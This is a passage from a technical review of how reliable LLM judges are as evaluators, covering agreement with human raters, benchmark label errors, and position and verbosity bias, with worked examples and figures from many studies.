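A judge's verdicts may also become less repeatable when a seemingly trivial setting changes. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, kept a judge's prompt and random seed fixed and changed only the output format, from a small structured record to a bare digit. On a five-point scale, the judge gave the same verdict in both formats for 47% of 500 items.

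Some statistics that look like measures of a judge's reliability mostly describe the test items. One is KR-20, which psychologists use to measure how consistently the questions on a test rank the people who take it. On science answers checked by Claude Haiku 4.5, Zhu got a KR-20 of 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the correct ones. A judge that never erred would therefore have scored about the same, so 0.52 doesn't show that the judge is mediocre. In simulations with the judge's error rate held constant, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Anyone who has correct labels can easily apply Zhu's remedy, which is to calculate the same statistic on those labels and report it next to the judge's.

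Validity is harder to test, because it requires changing the quality of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes too. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, made small edits to scientific claims. Some edits changed only the format or word order and left the meaning alone. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for example by deleting a "may" or extending a finding to a wider population. Three people confirmed which edits changed the meaning. Chen and colleagues then set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. This makes the comparison between judges fair but limits how many changes they can catch. At those thresholds, seven judges responded to only 32% of the edits that changed the meaning, and to 21% of the deleted hedges. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56%. All seven were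 small or low-priced models, so stronger judges may do better, but many people would use cheap models for bulk grading.

### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

A judge can get many pairs wrong and still rank the systems correctly, because random errors average out. Judging is also easier when the systems differ greatly in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of pairs when the two models were closely matched and on nearly 100% when one was much stronger.

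Jha shows the same thing by comparing two groups of people, without a model judge. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two experts assessed each of 10,461 pairs of responses from six models. Jha took the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2%, but they ranked the six models in the same order.

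That result depended partly on luck. Replacing one group of raters with the other typically moved the gap between two models by 2.6 percentage points, and two of the six models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates a 38% chance that this pair would swap places. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, there is an 86% chance that at least one would change place, and with twenty it is close to certain. Public leaderboards often list dozens of models with similar scores.

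The company with the medical assistants may therefore find the same judge good enough for one purpose but not for another. If the new assistant is clearly better than the old one, a judge with mediocre item-level agreement will probably still rank it higher, and the company keeps most of the saving. If the company wants to block unsafe answers one at a time, the judge's errors no longer cancel out, and its correct ranking of the two assistants is almost no evidence that it can identify those answers reliably. Training a model on the judge's verdicts is closer to blocking individual answers than to comparing assistants.

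### How far people agree with one another

On MT-Bench, two people agreed on 81% of the pairs when both had a preference, and on 63% with ties included. The second figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, in the middle of the range for the 21 judges. Strong judges already agree with a person about as well as another person does, which is probably why MT-Bench separates them so poorly.

A simple model shows how human disagreement limits a judge's agreement with human raters. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each person independently picks it with probability p. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.81 when p is about 0.89. A judge that was always right would match a person's label only 89% of the time. On the same assumptions, GPT-4's 85% agreement would mean that it was right on 94% of pairs, more often than the people it was compared with. I would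 not put much weight on the 94%, because people and models may prefer the same polished but wrong answer, which raises agreement without raising accuracy.

Several recent studies report how often human raters agree with each other alongside how often the judge agrees with them, which makes the judge's figure much easier to interpret. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses a judge to decide whether a model's response shows a specific undesirable behaviour. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) uses one to classify how models respond when a user disputes a claim, and *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to rate how strongly an answer endorses limiting human rights.

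| Study and type of verdict | Judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA*, yes or no | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, outcome of the disputed claim | kappa 0.52 | kappa 0.54 |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, five-point scale | 80% with one person, 62% with the other | 56% (kappa 0.43) |

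The samples are small, at 90 to 320 responses, but in all three the judge's ratings are about as close to a person's as another person's are. That is reassuring about the judge, but if two people choose the same point on a scale only 56% of the time, a judge that agrees with them equally often still leaves a lot of doubt about any single rating.

Claims that a judge matches or beats people can also rest on an unfair comparison. Researchers often compare the judge with the median of several people's ratings, but compare individual people with each other. The median is steadier than any one rating, so it is easier to agree with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this by comparing each person with the median of the other raters. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles graded scales and more than two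 raters. In one of their data sets, six people rated how well 400 notes by programmers explain the reason for a code change. GPT-4's alpha with the median was 0.75, which was higher than people's alpha with one another (0.69) but lower than a person's alpha with the median of the others (0.78).

Across three software tasks, the best judges from the original studies all scored below people on this fairer comparison, though the difference on one task could have been due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were no more consistent with the human ratings overall. Human disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because these newer models also fell short on code summaries that all three raters had scored identically. On those summaries, their alphas for how completely the summary covered the code were 0.52 to 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement. A better prompt might close some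 of the gap, because He and colleagues reused the original studies' prompts, and a judge that is always one point too strict gets a lower alpha even if it ranks everything correctly.

Judges' agreement with human raters varies widely by task. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 data sets with human ratings. When GPT-4o checked whether summaries were faithful to their sources, its kappa was 0.72, against 0.74 for a single person compared with the pooled human labels. On one set of chatbot conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.05 and a single person 0.58. On a set about the safety of conversations, GPT-4o scored −0.24, which is worse than chance, though people scored only 0.27. The models also agreed with people less on machine-written text, which is mostly what judges grade, than on human-written text. These models are now old and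 the exact scores are out of date, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a judge's agreement on one task will carry over to another.

Agreement also depends on who supplies the labels. For ratings on graded scales, Bavaresco and colleagues found that every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Jha found the same with three newer open models, which matched the crowdworkers' majority verdict 4 to 7 percentage points more often than the experts'. A company that needs expert judgement could therefore overestimate how well its model judge agrees with experts if it checks the model against cheaper crowd labels.

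Human disagreement raises the cost of checking a judge, because one label per item may not be enough. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the judge did better where the raters agreed more. If the company with the medical assistants pays three experts to label each of its 500 pairs, the labels cost $7,500 instead of $2,500. The saving over having one expert label all 10,000 pairs then drops from 19-fold to about 6.5-fold. If the company would otherwise have had three experts label every pair, the saving stays near 20-fold.

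### Labels that are wrong

Test sets with objectively correct answers avoid some of these problems, but their labels contain mistakes too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looks for these mistakes with a method from educational testing. If stronger students are more likely than weaker ones to get a question wrong, the answer key may be at fault. Land and Bikel applied this method to the verdicts of 114 models on nearly 21,000 items. In JudgeBench they flagged 14% of the knowledge items, 7% of the mathematics items, 5% of the reasoning items and 3% of the coding items. In the two chat sections of RewardBench they flagged 13% and 10%. In one item, the answer labelled as better wrongly claims that women customarily lead business meetings in Japan.

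When GPT-5.4 reviewed the flagged items from all the test sets, it classed 81% as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 was reviewing the disagreements of other strong models, so a mistake that they all share could pass for a faulty label. Still, a perfect judge would disagree with the wrong labels, so among the top JudgeBench scores, at around 95% agreement, a slightly higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better judge. It could even mean that a model has learned the errors. Land and Bikel found that one model trained specifically to score answers matched the suspect labels on preference tests 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They suggest that it may have seen the labels in training or been tuned too closely to these tests.

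Labels can also be correct and still be a weak test of a judge. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors only on surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The predictors reproduced 67% of the human votes on MT-Bench and 62% of the labels on RewardBench, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge could therefore get much of the way to a respectable agreement score without understanding either answer. This doesn't prove that the voters were superficial, because better answers may well be longer and tidier.

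### When the judge and the human differ

Defenders of LLM judges can reasonably argue that when a judge and human raters disagree, the humans are sometimes wrong. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that people miss errors in long answers, favour answers that confirm their false beliefs, and are too inconsistent to serve as a gold standard. On the paper's harder comparisons, human raters contradicted themselves on 33% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. The best models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did so on nearly a quarter.

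Zheng and colleagues have more direct evidence. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, they showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their verdict in 34%. Some of those willing to change had presumably overlooked something, but others may have given in to a fluent argument. We can't tell how many without a comparison in which raters saw equally fluent arguments for the wrong answer.

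The reply is a good reason not to treat every mismatch as a failure, but it doesn't justify dropping human labels. Feng and colleagues propose assessing judges by their consistency alone, and across 13 models the judges' consistency scores closely track their accuracy on LLMBar, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. Yet a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. Bavaresco and colleagues also worry that people and models may agree because they share a bias, in which case even high agreement would prove little.

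When a question has a correct answer, such as whether a proof is valid or a dose is safe, someone can settle a mismatch by checking, ideally without knowing which verdict came from the judge. Each check is slow and expensive, but the company would only have to check the mismatches, which would be 75 of its 500 pairs at 85% agreement, and some of the matches, to find errors that the judge and the experts share. Questions of taste may have no right answer, in which case the best a judge can do is disagree with people about as often, and in about the same way, as they disagree with each other.

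## Position bias, the preference for an answer's place in the prompt

Finding a judge's mistakes usually takes human labels, but position bias can be detected without them by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. The better answer should win both times, so if the winner changes, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever answer an expert would prefer. Position bias is also easy to remove from averages, but much harder to remove from individual verdicts.

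### Flip rate and directional bias

Two measures of how answer order affects a judge can differ a lot. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers are swapped. Directional bias is how far one position's share of wins is from 50% when every pair is shown in both orders.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and has to name a winner each time. On 70 pairs it picks the same answer twice. On the other 30 it picks the same place twice, so the winner changes, and the flip rate is 30%. If 24 of those flips favour the first place and 6 favour the second, the first place wins once on each of the 70 stable pairs and twice on each of the 24. That makes 118 of 200 judgments, or 59%, so the directional bias is 9 percentage points above an even split. If the flips split 15 and 15, the first place wins 100 of 200 and the directional bias is zero, but the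 flip rate is still 30%.

In general, if f₁ is the share of pairs that flip in favour of the first place and f₂ the share that flip in favour of the second, then

directional bias = (f₁ − f₂) / 2

and without ties it can never exceed half the flip rate.

Directional bias distorts comparisons between systems. Suppose the company with the two medical assistants always shows the new one first, and the assistants are equally good. The new assistant wins 35 of the 70 stable verdicts and all 24 flips that favour the first place, which gives it 59% of the comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons the margin of error is about 1 point, so this looks like a clear improvement. If the flips split 15 and 15 instead, the new assistant correctly wins 50%, but three in ten of the individual verdicts still depend on the order, which would matter if the company trained a model on them.

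On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured a directional bias of only 2 points for MiniMax M2.7 but a flip rate of 18%, the second highest of the 17 judges for which they report one. Some of those flips may be noise, because M2.7 was also the least repeatable of the 17 on that test set. Asking a judge the same question twice in the same order helps separate noise from the effect of position. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this in *Will the Judge Flip?* with four small open models, set to give their most probable output every time. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

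### What the early studies found

Zheng and colleagues described position bias in 2023, in the study that introduced MT-Bench. They had the model judge each pair of answers in both orders and called it a tie if the verdicts conflicted, a rule that many evaluations still use. Also in 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that the order of the answers could change how models ranked. They found that verdicts conflicted less often when the two answers' scores were further apart.

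Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, ran a much larger test, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and over 150,000 evaluations. The tasks came from MT-Bench and from DevBench, a set of software-design problems. On MT-Bench, the judges picked the same winner in both orders on 57% to 82% of pairs. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most consistent. Claude 3 Haiku was among the least consistent, and on DevBench it picked the same winner in both orders only 23% of the time and strongly favoured the second answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either place on MT-Bench but noticeably favoured the second on DevBench. Answer length had very little effect.

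Shi and colleagues' best-known finding is that position matters most when the two answers are close in quality. This is plausible, but part of the pattern comes from how they measured quality. They took a model's win rate according to the same judge, counted a pair as half a win if the judge's choice flipped when the answers swapped places, and used the win rate's distance from 50% as the quality gap. Frequent flips therefore make the answers look closer in quality than they may be. If a judge flips on 40% of pairs, no model can have a win rate above 80%, so the measured gap can't exceed 30 points.

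Other evidence still supports the finding. Norman and colleagues found that the average flip rate rose from 10% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, where the wrong answer contains only a subtle error. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead fell from about 4% to 2%. These two judges are also the best at finding those errors, so the flip rate seems to depend on whether the judge can tell the answers apart.

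### Why recent results disagree

Results from 2026 range from almost no position bias to a large one. Norman and colleagues report directional biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and called it negligible. *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) had four language models compare definitions from dictionaries and from the models themselves. The judges chose the first definition in 65.7% of 8,000 comparisons.

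The first two studies measure bias on different scales, and converting their results to the same scale widens the disagreement. Norman and colleagues define bias as the distance between one half and the share of wins that goes to the answer shown first. Soumik subtracts the second answer's share from the first's, which gives a number twice as large for the same judge. The judge in the example above would score 0.09 on Norman and colleagues' scale and 0.18 on Soumik's, so Soumik's 0.04 corresponds to only 0.02 on Norman and colleagues' scale.

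The test material explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. Soumik measured position bias on 50 pairs of identical answers and let the judges declare a tie. A judge can pass this test just by noticing that the texts are the same, so passing shows little about how it handles two different answers of similar quality. Norman and colleagues also allowed ties but used real answers from different chatbots.

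Soumik's own results on real answers suggest that Flash favours the answer placed first. In 400 MT-Bench comparisons, each judged in a single order, it chose the first answer 212 times and the second 171 times. When Soumik had Flash judge the pairs in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, wins fell by 28 for the answers originally placed first and by 6 for the others. A judge without position bias should lose about as many of each. The other four judges also lost more first-place wins than second-place ones. For Flash, these numbers imply a bias of very roughly 0.03 on Norman and colleagues' scale, well below their figure of 0.125.

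Some of the remaining difference may come from their setup, since they switched off Flash's built-in reasoning. Their bias figures also need some caution, because for nine of the 17 judges with both measures, the directional bias is more than half the flip rate, which is impossible if every verdict names a winner. Flash, for example, has a bias of 0.125 and a flip rate of 0.122. Ties could explain this if they count as comparisons that the first answer did not win. An unbiased judge that declares 10% of comparisons ties would then score 0.05. The published figures would also fit the flip rates much better if they were on the wider scale, in which case Flash's bias would be about 0.06. Either way, the figures are probably more useful for identifying the most biased judges than for estimating how biased they are.

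Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the task hard in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian, kept the summaries to about the same length, and required four judges to pick a winner. Flip rates, the share of verdicts that changed when the summaries swapped places, ranged from 24% to 53%.

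| Study | Answers compared | Lean towards one place | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Different chatbot answers, ties allowed | 0.2 to 19.2 points | 4% to 19% |
| Soumik | Identical answers, ties allowed | up to 2 points | – |
| Piaget and colleagues | Dictionary definitions | 15.7 points | – |
| Zarei and colleagues | Summaries of similar length, no ties | 0.5 to 25.6 points | 24% to 53% |

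Allowing ties doesn't reliably make a judge less sensitive to order. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option to the same prompt, the share of pairs whose verdicts conflicted when the order was swapped rose in six of eight settings. In one of them, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice less often, but on 26% of pairs it named a winner in one order and called a tie in the other. DeepSeek V3.1 almost never answered "equal", yet its share of conflicting verdicts rose from 53% to 70% in the setting where the article came before the summaries. Mentioning a tie seems to have changed how it chose between the two summaries.

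Results for one task may not hold for another, even with the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a small study from 2026, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) found the opposite preference on news summaries. Among pairs where GPT-4o-mini chose the same place twice, it chose the second place 273 times and the first 27 times. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second place 794 times and the first once, although its bias on MT-Bench was only 4 points. When the answers were swapped, GPT-4o kept its verdict on 76% of the MT-Bench pairs in the study by Shi and colleagues, but on only 45% of the research proposals in *Ideation Arena* (2026), where the rates for ten other judges were between 71% and 93%. To know its judge's position bias, a team has to measure it on its own material.

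### What is known about the causes

The design of language models gives position some influence on any task, including judging. Most chatbots use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically that, over many layers, this mask shifts attention towards the beginning of a text. The usual methods for encoding word order have a competing effect, favouring nearby text.

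Experiments on small models support the idea that reading direction contributes to position bias. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained networks to recall lists of items. A network that processed the list strictly from left to right recalled the beginning best, while T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, had no such preference. The simplest version of the theory predicts that very deep models attend almost entirely to the first token, but *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) points out that modern large models don't behave that way.

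These mechanisms may cause judges to favour one answer over another, but this is still conjecture. The studies concern attention and recall, and attending more to early text can't alone explain why some judges favour the second answer.

Prompt layout clearly affects position bias, at least for summaries. Zarei and colleagues placed the article either before or after the two summaries, and in seven of eight settings the judge favoured the summary next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs, and whichever came second on 1%. With the article last, the figures were 7% and 26%. The model and the summaries were the same, so a fixed preference for first or second place can't explain the reversal.

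Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't find a difference in quality. This fits the evidence that close pairs flip more often, but they have not shown it directly. In their data, the pairs that flipped were hardly more similar in wording or structure than the pairs that didn't. They argue that all the summaries were so similar that any pair could flip. That may be right, but testing it would require people's judgments of how much the summaries differed in quality, which the study did not have.

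### Judging each pair in both orders

The standard remedy is position swap, in which the judge sees each pair twice. Suppose the candidate answers are X and Y:

1. In the first call, X appears as answer A and Y as answer B. The judge replies "A".
2. In the second call, Y appears as A and X as B. The judge replies "A" again.
3. A script translates the letters back into answers, so the first verdict is for X and the second for Y.
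4. The verdicts conflict, so the script records a tie. If the second reply had been "B", X would have won both times and the script would have recorded a win for X.

When the two orders produce different verdicts, researchers can average the results instead of declaring a tie. If each verdict is a simple vote, X and Y get half a win each, which affects the win rate the same way a tie does. Averaging makes a difference when the judge returns probabilities or scores. If it gives X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and 40% when X comes second, the average is 65% and X wins. The tie rule would ignore how much stronger one preference was than the other.

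Swapping the two answers is a good test for position bias because it changes only their order. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) makes the more general point that a judge's verdicts alone are usually not enough to determine how much of its preference is bias and how much reflects real quality. Position is the exception because the same two answers can be judged in both orders.

Removing the bias doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate, though. Soumik compared single calls with position swap on 400 MT-Bench pairs and about 200 LLMBar pairs, and counted how often the result matched the human label:

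| Judge | MT-Bench, one order → both | LLMBar, one order → both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 66.7% | 83.5% → 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 58.8% | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 66.5% | 73.4% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% → 68.0% | 66.5% → 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 68.2% | 80.0% → 78.5% |

Position swap raised accuracy on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Only Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the study's 20 comparisons. On LLMBar, position swap lowered every judge's accuracy, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

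Most of this contrast probably comes from how the two test sets treat ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while Flash on its own did so for 4%. Position swap raised Flash's share to 13%, and some of the new ties matched human ones. In LLMBar, every pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong.

Suppose a judge's verdict flips when the answers swap places on 20 of 100 LLMBar pairs. Each flipped pair has one right verdict and one wrong one, so a single call in random order gets about 10 of the 20 right. The tie rule gets none of them right, so accuracy falls by about 10 points. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points would therefore fit a flip rate of around 22%. The loss arises because Soumik's scoring gives no credit for ties, not because the judge has become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. If a tie earned half a point, most of the loss would disappear.

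Whether to keep those guesses depends on what happens to the ties. Ties give a company a useful list of difficult cases if it can send them to an expert, but a company that has to pick one answer every time might as well toss a coin. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas written by models, reports pairs with conflicting verdicts separately as ones the judge couldn't resolve. It also warns against counting the two orders as independent observations. Treating 20,000 verdicts on 10,000 pairs as 20,000 independent observations makes the result look more certain than it is.

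A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. On JudgeBench, the four small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested were right on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where their verdict stayed the same. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested 18 judges in both orders and concluded that averaging the two orders makes results more robust but does not itself make them more accurate. Averaging lowered the score of one judge, Qwen3.6, because the judge gave unusable replies in the second order on 67 pairs that it had judged correctly in the first.

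In the medical example, the second call accounts for only $75 of the $2,650 total. The extra time may matter more for a service that judges live traffic. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict flips from the first call alone, using the model's internal activations just before the verdict. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, the classifier rated the flipping pair as riskier 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A service could then make a second call only for risky pairs. They didn't test how much this would save, and it requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't give.

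### Randomising the order

A cheaper option is to judge each pair once, in a random order. Over many pairs, each system appears first about half the time, so any advantage from appearing first helps both equally. In the example with 24 and 6 flips, two equally good assistants would each win 50% on average, as with position swap.

Randomising the order can be a better use of a fixed budget than judging every pair in both orders. Suppose the company can afford 20,000 calls, the assistants are equally good and the flip rate is 30%. Judging 10,000 pairs in both orders estimates the win rate to within about ±0.8 points. Judging 20,000 different pairs once each, in random order, narrows this to about ±0.7. Under these assumptions, randomising is more precise whenever the flip rate is below 50%. The company must have enough questions, though, and the extra answers must cost little to generate.

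Randomising the order does not remove the bias from individual verdicts, however. When a pair's verdict changes with the order, the winner still depends on which order was used, and the results don't show which pairs these are. Screening and training rely on each verdict, so position swap is worth the second call. A company that only wants to know which assistant is better can randomise the order for most pairs and judge a few hundred in both orders to measure the flip rate.

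If the order was neither balanced nor random, a statistical correction may help. Leaderboards often use a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and predicts who wins from the difference. *OSCAR* (2026) adds a term for position, so that in simplified form

P(first answer wins) = σ(γ(s₁ − s₂) + β)

where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the systems behind the first and second answers, γ is how strongly the judge responds to quality, β is its preference for the first place, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With equally strong systems, a β of 0.36 gives the first answer a 59% chance of winning. Leaving β out can make a judge look less discerning than it is. In one calculation, a judge with a true γ of 1 appeared to have a γ of only 0.08 when its position effect was large (β = 4). The correction changed which model came top of a leaderboard,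 although it also adjusted for answer length and for judges favouring their own model family, so position may not be the only reason.

### Lists and rating scales

Ranking several answers at once saves calls, but their order can affect the result in more ways. Two answers have two possible orders, three have six and five have 120, so trying all of them soon becomes impractical. A common compromise is to rotate the answers so that each takes each place once, which requires five calls for five answers.

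Shi and colleagues tested four judges on lists of three answers, rotating the order of the answers between calls. GPT-4o picked the same winner in both calls on 76% of pairs and in all three calls on 68% of lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 82% to 67%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 70% to 34%. Some decline is expected because three verdicts have to match instead of two, but consistency fell most for the weakest of the four judges.

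When a model ranks a list of answers, the average position bias can be small. In 15,000 rankings of five answers, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that an answer's chance of being ranked first varied only from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place, compared with 20% if there were no bias. As with pairs, individual results can still be unstable. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found that reducing the average advantage of certain places was not enough to make models' rankings of recommendations consistent.

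*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) improved judgments of factual accuracy by showing the same answers in shuffled orders and combining the results. Repeating the original order the same number of times brought little or no comparable benefit, which makes sense if the error comes from the order rather than random variation.

A weakness of rotation is that it mostly keeps the same neighbours together. When A, B, C, D is rotated, B comes directly after A in three of the four orders. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) tested orders that vary the neighbours evenly, and flips on order-sensitive items fell for all five judges. For Qwen3.8, they fell from 12.0% to 8.7% and accuracy rose by 3 points. For Llama 3.1, they fell from 23.5% to 19.7%, but accuracy barely changed.

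Order can matter even when the judge sees only one answer. In direct scoring, the prompt often lists a description for each score, so the judge is effectively answering a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rearranged the descriptions so that each of five scores appeared equally often in each position. Without position bias, the judge would pick the score in each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the score listed last 31% of the time and the one listed first only 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the one listed first. Reordering the descriptions changed which answer scored highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

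Averaging scores over different orders brought them closer to human ratings, but mainly for judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten gave, so a team using direct scoring can get most of the benefit for three times the price of a single call.

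## Verbosity and formatting bias

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. A longer answer may deserve to win because it contains more. Formatting bias is a preference for headings, lists or bold type when the content is the same. Swapping or randomizing the order of answers doesn't correct either bias, because an answer keeps its length and formatting in any position.

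Suppose a patient asks an AI medical assistant about a mild burn. A short answer says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes and then cover it. A second answer adds 30 words explaining that a burn on the face, or one larger than the patient's hand, needs a doctor. A third instead adds 30 words saying that burns can be painful and that proper care matters. A judge that prefers the second answer to the first is judging correctly, but if it also prefers the third to the first, it has a verbosity bias. Counting words doesn't distinguish the useful detail in the second answer from the padding in the third, which is why studies of verbosity bias disagree so much.

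### Padded and truncated answers

The cleanest approach is to change an answer's length while controlling what happens to its content. To make 50 pairs, Soumik instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to expand short answers without adding facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. The right verdict on these pairs is a tie, and the score is the share on which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share on which it prefers the shorter one. For another 25 pairs, Soumik cut thorough answers at a sentence boundary, from an average of 485 words to about 182, so the shorter version lacked content and the longer one should win.

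| Judge | Padding score | Correct on truncated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

The truncation test can't rule out verbosity bias, because a judge that only counted words would score 1.00 on it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. A judge that ignored padding but noticed missing content would also score 1.00. Only the padding test separates the two, since the word counter would score +1 there and the other judge 0. The truncation test is more informative about GPT-4o and Claude. A general dislike of long answers could explain their near-zero padding scores, but it would also have made them do badly on the truncated pairs, and they didn't. Llama favored padding most strongly but made the most mistakes on truncation (3 of 25), so it wasn't simply counting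 words.

The samples are small. With 50 pairs the margin of error on a padding score can reach ±0.28, so Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the padded answers and Flash probably did. Soumik describes Claude as preferring concise answers, but −0.12 is well within the range that chance would produce for a judge with no preference. (One of the paper's summary claims gives all five judges a preference for brevity, which contradicts its own corrected figures.)

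The scores also depend on the prompt, and those in the table come from a minimal one. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning first, GPT-4o's padding score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding scored criteria and judging each pair in both orders raised them further, to +0.28 and +0.14. A team that picks GPT-4o because it ignores padding, and then improves the prompt, could introduce the bias without noticing.

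Nobody checked whether human readers found the padding worthless. An explanation can be easier to follow at 178 words than at 64 even if it contains no new facts, so some of Llama's +0.44 may be justified. In 16 of the 50 pairs, Flash's "expansion" was shorter than the original, so Soumik had to score by actual length. The differences between judges are more reliable than the absolute scores because all five judges saw the same pairs.

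Other tests use pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had a model lengthen the worse answer without adding information, then counted how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. They also reran the judge on the unaltered pair, which shows how many verdicts change through noise alone. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simpler measure that works on any labelled test set. The measure is the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is right minus its accuracy when the shorter one is right. A judge without a length bias should score about zero if the two groups of pairs are equally difficult.

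Some models instead favor shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which score answers numerically for use in training other models. On school mathematics problems, one from AllenAI picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56% when it was two to three times as long. Three others also did worse with the longer solutions. Only the fifth, based on the much older DeBERTa, did better with them, scoring 50% for concise solutions and 84% for verbose ones. Penalizing length in all five would therefore have corrected four of them in the wrong direction.

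### Correlations from near zero to large

Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias on MT-Bench as the correlation between the difference in the two answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that verbosity no longer needs to be a main concern with standard pairwise prompts, but warn that they tested only one prompt and one measure. Their judges include all five of Soumik's. Llama 3.3 70B, which scored +0.44 on padding, had a correlation of 0.0011.

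Both results could be right because the tests measure different things. Soumik tried to hold content constant, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary chatbot answers, in which length and quality vary together. If the longer answers in MT-Bench were worse on average, a judge could favor padding and still show no overall preference for length.

But people probably prefer the longer answers in MT-Bench. As described earlier, Chen and colleagues reproduced 67% of the human votes from surface features such as length and formatting alone. A judge that agrees with people most of the time should pick up some of their preference for length. Suppose people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, which is a correlation of 0.20 between being longer and winning. A judge that agrees with them 84% of the time, and whose disagreements have nothing to do with length, would choose the longer answer in

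0.84 × 0.60 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 57% of pairs,

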